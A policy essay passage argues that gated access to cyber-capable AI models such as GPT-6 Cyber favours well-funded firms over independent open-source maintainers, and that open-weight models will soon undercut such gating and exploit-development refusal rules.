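A large company can hire people to deal with applications, contracts and audits. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that gating protects firms with generous security budgets but leaves out the independent maintainers whose open-source software those firms depend on. A flaw in a small, unpaid project can expose thousands of companies that use it, so shutting out its maintainer also creates a risk for the verified companies.

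OpenAI has made much the same argument. Its *Daybreak securing the world* states that advanced defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". When the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI objected that such a process kept the best tools from defenders who needed them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at about 20 for GPT-5.6 and roughly 100 for Mythos 5. OpenAI itself now similarly restricts GPT-6 Cyber to selected users, though it has promised to widen access within weeks.

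Money is the easier part of the problem to solve. OpenAI set aside $10 million of free use for teams with a record of fixing open-source software and critical infrastructure in its *Trusted Access for Cyber* announcement, and now offers defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. It is also giving more individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue. But the test of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that Blue adds little for advanced work, and a maintainer who wants an exploit to prove that a flaw is urgent may still need Red.

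Small organisations without security staff usually buy protection from another company, but according to OpenAI's help page for Trusted Access, customers could not extend it to their own clients or build it into products they sell. The rule is there because OpenAI can't vet people it never meets, but it also means that a clinic can't easily benefit through the firm that looks after its computers. A developer could vet such firms and require them to check each client's authority over the systems concerned, though it would then have to rely on the firms' checks.

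### Models that need no account

These checks don't apply to an open-weight model that an attacker has downloaded. O'Shei accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber gives major vendors a head start, but expects the rest of the software world to face equivalent models later. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar skill would appear around May or June 2027.

The value of the head start depends partly on who has access during those months. A programme that finds hundreds of flaws in Linux helps everyone who updates Linux, including people who never qualified for an account, but it does not help the maintainer of a small project that no verified user has examined.

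Once equivalent open-weight models arrive, Anthropic's rule for vulnerability finding would relax, because searches those models can do would no longer count as high-uplift. Its rule for exploit development would not change. Attackers could then build exploits with a downloaded model while Fable 5 still refused exploit requests from unverified defenders, unless Anthropic changed the category or those defenders also switched to the downloaded model.
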